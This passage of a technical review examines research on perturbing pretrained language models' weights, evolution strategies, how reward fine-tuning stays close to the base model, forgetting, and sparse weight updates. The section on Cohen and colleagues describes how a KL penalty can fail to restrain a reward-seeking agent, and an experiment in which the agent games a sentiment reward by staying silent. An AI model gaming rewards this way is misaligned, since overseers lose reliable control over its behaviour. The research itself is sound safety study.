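where s is the score on a task, ε is the noise and m is the margin of improvement. They set σ to 0.005 and used instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Two of their tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

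The share of perturbed models that did at least as well as the base model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share that beat the base model by a margin such as 5% also rose with model size.

The 64% is less impressive given that about half of the perturbed models would match or beat the base model if noise changed a few answers at random and helped as often as it hurt. The rise at m = 0 therefore mainly shows that large models tolerate noise that ruins small ones. The rise at positive margins is better evidence that improvements are common.

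Pretraining is essential for this kind of guessing. When Gan and Isola used it to search around untrained networks, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every network size. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, adding noise to the weights hardly changed the shape of the network's predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other curves, networks with nearby weights continued the same curve in many different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, and its neighbours varied little. The new prior thus depends heavily on the pretraining data, unlike the prior of a random network.

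Gan and Isola also conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others. They ranked 500 perturbed models on each of seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks)

D is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it rose with model size. But D would also be near 1 if the rankings reflected only luck on the test questions. Real trade-offs between tasks should make the correlations negative and push D above 1, up to a maximum of about 1.17 for seven tasks. Scoring each perturbed model on two separate sets of questions from the same task would show how much of its ranking is stable.

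### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned random guessing into a training method called RandOpt. It draws N perturbed models, scores each on 200 training questions and keeps the best K. All K models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The main experiments used N = 5,000, K = 50 and noise levels of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, which are smaller than the level used to measure density.

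The paper compares RandOpt with PPO, evolution strategies and GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same question instead of using a critic. It describes the training compute as equal, but its formulas and settings give PPO only about half as much as RandOpt. At test time, RandOpt with K = 50 needs 50 times as much compute as a single model.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The K = 1 results come from *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026), and the rest come from Gan and Isola.

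| Model and task | Base | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, K = 1 | RandOpt, K = 50 | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| OLMo3-7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
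| OLMo3-7B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

Most of RandOpt's gain disappears when only one perturbed model answers. In Zhang, Yang and Kasneci's results for five base models on five tasks, RandOpt beats both PPO and GRPO in 18 of the 25 cases when 50 perturbed models answer (K = 50), but in only 3 when one does (K = 1). The average scores imply that the best single perturbed model is only about 1.6 points better than the base model.

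On Countdown, the best perturbed version of Llama-3.1-8B is no better than the original, yet 50 such versions score 63.6% when they vote on each answer. Voting can produce this gain even if none of the versions is especially good at the task. If each of 50 models has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and their wrong answers rarely coincide, the right answer gets about five votes and usually wins.

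Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, also found small gains for single models. They ran the search five times on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, with 1,000 draws each time. The chosen model averaged 66.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for the base model, and 14.6% on Countdown, compared with 12.2%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored about five points above the base model on the selection questions but one point below it on the test. The same selection error makes the luckiest of many equal policies look best. The size of the K = 1 gain remains uncertain. For this model on GSM8K, Cendra and colleagues quote a score of 67.9% from Gan and Isola, while Zhang, Yang and Kasneci list 59.1%.

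But the high-scoring draws reflect more than luck. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci split the best 50 perturbations for each model and task into random halves, and in all 25 cases the two halves varied along similar directions more than chance would predict. They also combined the better perturbations out of 500 into one weighted update, checked it on separate questions, and in some cases repeated the process. The resulting single model beat the base model by 8.1 points on average. This procedure is more like a step or two of evolution strategies than like guessing. The noise evidently contains usable information about the task, though little of it is in any single draw.

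### Format and reasoning

Some of the improvement comes from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola compared the vote with the base model on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with N = 3,000 and K = 50. The vote was right on 86.7% of the questions. On 19.0%, the base model had already found the right number but had written it in a format that the checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the base model's answer was wrong and the vote corrected it. The vote was wrong on 0.7% that the base model had answered correctly.

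Format thus accounts for about 60% of the newly correct answers. These figures also imply that the base model scored about 56% under this checker, but it scored 79.8% in the main comparison, so the measured gain depends heavily on how strictly the answers are graded. The 12.3% may also overstate the improvement in reasoning, because it compares one answer from the base model with a vote over 50 answers. Gan and Isola found that a large part of GRPO's gain on this task was also due to format.

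### Matching the result without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed the weight noise in stages. On Countdown, OLMo3-7B scored 66.6% by itself and 90.8% with the full RandOpt method. Adding noise to only one component of the network's first block, such as one matrix in its attention layer, recovered at least 85% of the gain.

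They then used the same frozen model for every voter and gave each voter its own list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The program added these numbers to the token scores at every step, so a voter that slightly favoured "therefore" did so in every answer. The rest of the procedure was unchanged. With 5,000 draws, this did about as well as weight noise. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and the other six split evenly between the two methods.

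With a strong model, voting alone often does as well as RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues sampled answers from the unaltered OLMo3-7B at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common one. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt with 5,000 draws. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for the same kind of vote, which made weight noise look much more valuable. Selection matters more for weaker models. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, voting alone scored at most 34.3% on Countdown, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt.

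Dufour and colleagues explain the match with a linear approximation, in which a small change in the weights just shifts the token scores. In OLMo3-7B, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the most likely token at a noise level of σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. It is therefore much more accurate for the noise used in RandOpt than for the σ = 0.005 that Gan and Isola used to measure density.

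The success of the vote is therefore weak evidence that there are experts near the base weights. This objection applies less to the density measurements, because they score each perturbed model separately. Dufour and colleagues accept that the neighbourhood may contain useful structure, and argue only that the gains do not require it.

### Evolution strategies with thirty copies

Evolution strategies do produce a single improved model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, 30 noisy copies of the current model answer the training questions, always choosing the most likely next token. The algorithm then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies with high rewards, much as in Salimans and colleagues' work on Atari games. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies for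 networks with only a few million weights.

On Countdown, evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO for all seven models in the study. They raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO reached 55.1% and GRPO 54.2%. They raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 8.1% to 61.2%, while PPO reached 42.8% and GRPO 51.3%.

These last two numbers cast doubt on RandOpt's most striking win. Gan and Isola report about 10% for both PPO and GRPO with the same Llama model on Countdown, so training apparently did not improve the model. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, *Neural Thickets* instead reports higher reinforcement-learning scores, about 14% compared with at most 0.5% in the study by Qiu and colleagues. The two papers' results for evolution strategies agree to within about a percentage point for both models. Comparisons with reinforcement learning in this literature therefore depend heavily on how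 well it was tuned.

It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because 30 random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions capture on average only about four billionths of the squared length of the gradient. Nearly all of each update is random movement unrelated to the task. The method can work only if most of that movement does little harm, which suggests that the reward is almost flat in most directions around the base model. But as with the Atari games, the success of a search with many steps does not measure the density of solutions.

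### Which behaviours random noise finds

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran a broader test for good solutions near pretrained weights in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They sampled 300 perturbed versions of each of 18 language models at several noise levels, chose the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested those on 64 new ones. They called a perturbed model an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the base model by at least 10 points on the new questions. This rule guards against lucky selection and doesn't involve voting.

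On GSM8K, they found experts for 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the selected models were experts, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6, and at most 3% for ten of the models. Size alone doesn't determine the share, although a model that already answers almost everything correctly can't gain 10 points.

Gröger and colleagues also searched for experts in nine specific behaviours, such as answering in French, writing in bullet points and copying the input. They found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour.

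To explain why random search found experts for some behaviours and not others, the researchers trained each model to show each behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every layer. They then lengthened, shortened and rotated these vectors and recorded how many of the altered versions kept at least half of the effect. A behaviour that survives large alterations has a wide region. Random search found experts for none of the combinations in the quarter with the narrowest regions, compared with 17% of those in the quarter with the widest. None of the 18 models produced an expert for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, which were answering in French, talking like a pirate and writing as a grumpy critic.

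Finding no success in 300 draws shows only that the density at that noise level is probably below 1%, so these behaviours may not be extremely rare. Width also explains only part of the pattern. Among the eight models that had any experts, the rank correlation between width and the share of experts was 0.43.

Gröger and colleagues argue that the GSM8K experts and a model trained on GSM8K with added vectors reach the same state, but their measurements suggest the two are less similar than that. The activation changes in the experts and in the trained model had a median cosine similarity of 0.23, and the trained model solved 1.36 times as many of an expert's newly solved problems as chance would predict.

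### What pretraining has already paid for

A high density means that a behaviour is cheap to reach from the base model, but not that it is simple in absolute terms. The improbability of reaching it from a random initialisation has two parts:

total bits ≲ B + log₂(1/δ)

Here B is the improbability, in bits, of landing in the cloud around the base model. To estimate it roughly, suppose the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the pretrained weights have a similar spread, and the cloud has a standard deviation of 0.005. Then B is about 2 bits per weight, or about 65 billion bits for a model with 32 billion weights. A density of 64% adds only 0.6 bits to this. The true total is probably far below this upper limit, because many weights hardly matter and many distant settings compute equally good functions. But almost all of the total comes from reaching the cloud around the base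 model, which pretraining has already done.

Behaviours become easier to train into a model as pretraining proceeds. Gröger and colleagues trained added vectors on successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to make it answer in languages with non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors worked for 7 or 8 of 42 scripts. After 105 billion tokens, they worked for 38 to 41. The regions for ten other behaviours grew later, from 17% of the tested area at the end of the main pretraining stage to 40% in the released base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning.

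Instruction tuning may therefore account for part of the density that Gan and Isola measured around their models. It doesn't always help, though. When Gröger and colleagues ran the GSM8K search from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 68% of the selected models were experts, compared with only 25% when they started from the instruction-tuned version.

The coding-theorem bound still applies to the cloud if one treats the base weights as known:

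P(f | θ₀) ≤ 2^(−K(f | θ₀) + c)

A function that is common near the base model must have a short description for someone who already has that model, even if describing it from scratch would take billions of bits. But as with random weight guessing, good solutions can be dense even if no single function is common.

The bound is also still one-sided, so a behaviour can be easy to describe to a model but rare among models with nearby weights. In the French example, the instruction "answer in French" fully describes the behaviour to a model that follows instructions, so its complexity given the base weights is tiny. Yet random noise never produced this behaviour, while noise often improved performance on maths problems.

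This result complicates Carlsmith's suggestion that a goal can add little complexity to a model because it only has to point to a concept the model already has. These models already know French, but a short pointer to it was not enough to make answering in French common in the cloud of nearby weights.

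## Reward fine-tuning and closeness to the base model

Adding random noise to a base model shows which policies are common nearby. Reward fine-tuning instead moves the model step by step towards policies that score well. Many policies could reach the same score, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the base model.

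They measure closeness by KL divergence. For a policy π and a base model π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log₂ [π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero if the two give the same probabilities, and it is large if π often gives answers that the base model rarely gives.

### The nearest policy that succeeds

The theoretical argument has three steps and applies to tasks with a single answer that is either right or wrong.

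If we sample answers from the base model and discard the wrong ones, the remaining answers keep their relative odds, so each right answer y has probability π₀(y)/π₀(S), where S is the set of right answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are always right, this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Its formula is the same as that of the Bayesian posterior in the classifier argument, with the base model's answer probabilities in place of the prior over functions.

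Second, a policy-gradient update moves the model towards imitating a filtered version of its own current answers. If the network cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly, the target is the closest one it can represent.

The third step is to repeat the filtering and imitating. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy closest to the base model among the always-correct policies that the network can represent. One condition is that each round of imitation is complete, or nearly so. Another is that the representable policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient kind of set. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's policies generally don't form one.

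Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

| Policy | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from base, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Nearest policy that is always right | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.32 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.32 |

All three trained policies earn full reward. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always give B produces the policy in the last row, whose divergence is more than three times the smallest possible. Reinforcement learning has no such outside target.

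However, ordinary gradient steps don't lead exactly to the second row. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses GRPO without a KL penalty and shows that, with every expected update, the more probable of two right answers increases its lead over the other because it is sampled more often. If the policy in the example consists of three adjustable scores and follows the exact gradient, it gives A about 96% of the time and B about 3% once its accuracy reaches 99%. Its divergence is then 1.10 bits, compared with 0.92 for the nearest policy with the same accuracy. The theorem therefore gives roughly the right distance in this example, but the wrong proportions of A and B.

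An explicit KL penalty restores the base model's proportions. *PivotRL* (2026), which describes a method for training tool-using agents, proves that the best policy under such a penalty keeps the base model's relative odds among the right answers and among the wrong ones. In the example, A would stay four times as probable as B.

Limited exploration also helps keep the fine-tuned policy close to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt in their language-model experiments. An answer to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 samples, so training will rarely reinforce it, however good it is.

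### Short in the base model's code

The most efficient code for the base model's answers uses about log₂(1/π₀(y)) bits for answer y. In the example, A takes 1.32 bits and B takes 3.32, which are also the KL divergences of the policies "always A" and "always B". For a policy that varies its answers, the KL divergence is the average code length minus the policy's entropy. The 80/20 policy uses 1.72 bits on average and has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so its KL divergence is 1.00 bit. A preference for low KL therefore favors answers that are short in the base model's code and, to some extent, policies that vary their answers.

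This is simplicity relative to one model. The earlier bound on the complexity of a policy's output implies that an answer that is short in the base model's code has a short description given the base weights. Without the weights, its description may be very long, as with the memorised poem. A one-line program can print a reply of 500 letter q's to a question about tax, but that reply may be long in the base model's code.

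A policy with low KL divergence from the base model keeps whatever biases pretraining produced, which may or may not favour short programs. The divergence also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Two policies that behave identically on every training prompt have the same KL divergence on those prompts, even if they behave very differently on others.

### What fine-tuned models forget

Shenfeld and colleagues developed their theory to explain catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task they trained many models with GRPO or another policy-gradient method, without a KL penalty, and many with supervised fine-tuning.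 They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and OpenVLA on opening and closing drawers.

As accuracy on the new task rose, the reward-trained models' old abilities hardly changed, while the supervised models lost a good deal, most of all in maths. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions led to the same trade-off in models whether they had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

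To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a much smaller task. A network saw a picture of a digit and had to name any digit that was odd or even to match, so it could succeed in many ways. They measured how much it forgot of how to classify pictures of clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence from the base network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

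The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π), which swaps the two policies in the theorem's KL divergence. This version is large when the new policy has stopped giving answers that the base model gives. The theorem's version did almost as well on the small task, explaining 93%.

The small task also allowed a direct test of whether low KL matters more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from the successful policy closest to the base model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a supervised model on the outputs of a reward-trained one, it matched that model's trade-off between learning the task and forgetting. I find this the best evidence in the paper, because the target distribution changed while the training method stayed supervised.

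### Is on-policy data the reason?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It trains the model on its own current answers, known as on-policy data, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own right answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that on-policy data, rather than training against wrong answers, explains why reinforcement learning behaves differently.

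In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and measured how much performance fell on the other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than GRPO across model families and sizes. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

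One of their comparisons doesn't fit the KL theory well. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept the right ones and fine-tuned on those. The first step of the theoretical argument implies that these answers come from the successful policy closest to the starting model, so imitating them should cause very little forgetting. But it caused much more forgetting than GRPO did for a similar gain on the target task. This is probably because training repeatedly on a limited sample pulls the model towards those particular answers and past the distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the target task lower. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the data) also reduced forgetting substantially.

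They explain the advantage of on-policy data with a toy model in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. If the policy is a single bell curve, reward-style training loses slightly more of its overlap with the old knowledge than supervised training does (0.70 compared with 0.64). If the policy starts with two bell curves, reward-style training moves the second to the new task and barely changes the first, whereas supervised training loses 0.12 of the old overlap. The benefit therefore depends on the base model already having a separate mode of behaviour near the new task.

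### Replications and challenges in 2026

*GFT* (2026) partly replicates the effect. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, supervised fine-tuning led to the largest KL divergence and severe forgetting on related benchmarks, while GRPO stayed close to the base model and largely kept its abilities. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar contrast theoretically, with reinforcement learning strengthening every strategy that works on the training task and supervised fine-tuning strengthening only the demonstrated ones. But one supervised Qwen3 model beat the reward-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training task.

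Other work challenges the claim that on-policy data is enough. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared two on-policy methods: GRPO and self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model grades every token of the model's own answers. After training on maths, self-distillation scored 56.4% on a maths competition benchmark, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After further training on science, tool use and coding, self-distillation's maths score fell to 34.4%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the base model. GRPO ended above the base model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did.

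The learning rate may affect forgetting more than the source of the data does. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match another's token probabilities. At the same learning rate, training on the student's own answers caused slightly more forgetting than training on other answers in nearly every comparison. In one setting, lowering the rate prevented most of the forgetting, with about the same accuracy on the new task. Distillation differs from learning from reward, but these results suggest that comparisons between methods need matched learning rates.

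Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO itself caused catastrophic forgetting when they trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence. They trace this to the prompts used to measure KL. Staying close to the old policy on the new task protects the old tasks only if the two kinds of task are similar enough. For an old task, they prove that

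drop in expected reward ≤ B √(H·D/2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and D is the average KL per token, in nats, on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.0001 nats per token still allows a drop of up to 22 percentage points. In their experiments, adding GRPO's usual KL penalty, measured on the new task, slowed learning and did not reduce forgetting.

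Distance from the base model may not fully determine forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two trained models drifted almost equally far from the base model, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. The experiment measured drift with a statistic other than KL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. In the same 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 that Shenfeld and colleagues used, reinforcement learning preserved more of the base model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

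### Simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a reward-trained model from drifting into behaviour the base model rarely shows. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this can fail because the base model only imitates people, and its predictions of what they would do are always uncertain.

Suppose an imitator is trained on 10,000 cases in which a person leaves a button alone, and it still assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to pressing it. If the person would never press the button, an agent that presses it with certainty has an infinite KL divergence from the person but a divergence of only about 13 bits from the imitator.

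Their theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the Solomonoff distribution, which gives shorter programs more prior probability. It states that once some event happens for the first time, some policy has nearly the highest achievable reward and a small total KL from the imitator from then on. This KL is at most roughly the length of a program that describes the reward function, recognises the event and searches for a high-reward policy, including a number that sets how much reward to aim for.

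The proof starts with any program that predicts the person's actions and adds the instruction "once this event has happened, act to get high reward instead". If the addition takes Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the old one's prior probability. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can change their relative probability. The imitator must therefore give the switch at least that share of its probability, and a policy that makes the switch diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over the rest of the agent's life.

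More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a chat with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction tuning, played the student and also served as the base policy. A separate model rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy at either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per 256-token episode.

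With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a cap of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. It used most of its nats at the start, because silence becomes easy to predict once it is established. For example, ten empty replies with a probability of 1% each would take 46 nats. If the probability rises to 50% for the second reply and 95% for each one after that, the total falls to 5.7 nats. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chat without raising the cap, silence became more frequent with 20 nats and no less frequent with 10.

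GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. So a KL limit of 20 nats still allowed a policy that was simpler and worse.

Cohen and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, since silence would be simple whatever the reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and they think both the model and the training were too weak to show the full effect. Language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, which could explain why silence stays close to the base model without any general preference for short programs. A better test would use an agent whose best replies follow a simple rule without repeating, such as counting upwards.

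The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it gets from any sufficiently plausible model of the person being imitated. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Agents that use tools over many turns

No one seems to have published measurements of either the low-KL preference or the effect Cohen and colleagues describe in language-model agents that use tools over many turns. In their tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues score a model by whether its calls match the correct ones, and the teacher in the Mixtral experiment takes many turns but has no tools.

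The closest evidence on forgetting comes from *PivotRL*, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on conversational tool use, software engineering, terminal commands and web browsing. Accuracy on these tasks rose by an average of 14.1 points, compared with 9.9 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On maths, science and coding tests that didn't involve acting as an agent, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 9.5.

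But this method includes a KL penalty, and during training the model generates only one turn at a time, starting from selected points in expert demonstrations. A program scores each turn. The result therefore can't show whether reward training alone would keep an agent close to its base model over a full task.

Reward training can also fail before closeness to the base model becomes relevant. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that GRPO alone gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model no meaningful gain on multi-turn tool use, and that its performance often collapsed. The model could barely do the task beforehand, so training had few successes to reinforce.

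A given KL per token is also less restrictive on long tasks. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens at an average KL of 0.001 nats per token reaches a total of 20 nats, which was enough for the teacher to stop talking in the Mixtral experiment.

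## How many weights reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes

Reward training tends to keep a language model's answers close to those of its base model, and early measurements suggested that it also leaves most of the weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The smaller share could be evidence that reward training favours simple changes, depending on why the other weights stay the same and how much information it takes to specify the ones that change.

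The comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms. Three of the algorithms, PPO, GRPO and PRIME (which also rewards intermediate steps), train a model on its own answers. The other four, including DPO, usually learn from a fixed collection of answers marked as better or worse, so they are reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. The changed weights were spread almost evenly over the layers, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The change to each weight matrix had nearly full rank, so it was not confined to a few directions.

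### What counts as unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if fine-tuning moved it by no more than 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For weights below about 0.002, this gap is smaller than 0.00001, so a weight can change and still be counted as unchanged. Lowering the tolerance from 0.00001 to 10^(−8) greatly reduces the share of unchanged weights in some models, from 96% to 72% in the model with the sparsest update and from 81% to 52% in one trained with PPO.

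Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same after training. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. In DeepScaleR, a small maths model trained with GRPO, 54% were unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance on the same model and found 77% unchanged.

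Under the stricter test, reinforcement learning still usually leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, but there are exceptions. Wu and colleagues list a supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with only 47% unchanged.

### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the remaining weights matter. They fine-tuned a model in full and noted which weights changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed the first time. They did this with DPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and with PRIME on a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model.

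The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% on five tests and the full run 40.3%. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the full run 69.8%, a difference of only 12 questions. The final weights were also close. 94% of them with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME were within 0.00001 of the full run's, and all the weights in both comparisons were within 0.0001.

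These figures make the two runs look more alike than they are, because the frozen weights match automatically. If the full DPO run left 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released model, then about a third of the weights that the second run trained ended up with different values from those in the full run. The looser tolerance is also easy to meet. At the learning rate used here, 5 × 10^(−7), a weight typically has to move in the same direction for about 200 steps to change by 0.0001. Much of the starting model might therefore match the fully trained one within this tolerance before any DPO training.

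The experiment shows that training can reach the same scores without changing the other weights, but identifying those weights required a full training run.

### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the sparsity by three effects, which they call gates. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer.

The KL gate limits the size of each step. A policy-gradient update changes the policy only slightly, and if the KL divergence between the policies before and after a step is at most K nats, then for small K the step has a length of at most about

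‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Here Δ is the change in the weights and μ is a lower bound on how sharply the KL divergence curves in the directions of the update. The inequality limits the length of a step but not the number of weights it changes. A step of length 0.1 could change one weight by 0.1 or each of 7 billion weights by about 0.0000012.

The geometry gate determines which weights change. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. Zhu and colleagues call the weights that contribute most to the strongest patterns "principal". They argue that a small step in the policy tends to leave these weights unchanged, because changing them would disturb the model's behaviour too much. Reinforcement learning did change principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

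The precision gate is rounding. Changes that are too small for bfloat16 to represent don't show up in the stored weights.

To test the geometry gate, Zhu and colleagues rotated matrices inside two attention layers without changing the network's function. In one of the layers, they also reordered the attention heads. After training, the weights that changed in those two layers overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in the layers they hadn't modified.

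This is good evidence that the pretrained weights determine where changes appear, but it doesn't show whether the cause is geometry or rounding. A rotation mixes the weights together, so it also changes which of them are small, and a small change survives rounding only in small weights. The same problem affects the finding about principal weights, since these tend to be large.

This objection applies less to measurements of whole matrices. Reinforcement learning barely changed the strengths of the main patterns in these matrices and rotated their directions only slightly, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The models trained with reinforcement learning included agents for web research, software engineering and other multi-turn tasks. But a training run with larger steps should also disturb the patterns more.

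### Seventy-eight steps of a millionth

Rounding alone can hide a surprising amount of training. Bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so as a rule of thumb, a weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before its stored value moves. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.02/256, or about 0.000078. (The exact distance depends on where the weight lies between two stored values. From the middle of a rounding interval near 0.02, it is 0.000061.)

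Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so each step is usually about as large as the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical of reinforcement learning, the weight of 0.02 needs 78 steps in the same direction before the change shows. If the steps went up and down at random, the distance would grow only with the square root of their number, and the change would take about 6,000 steps to show.

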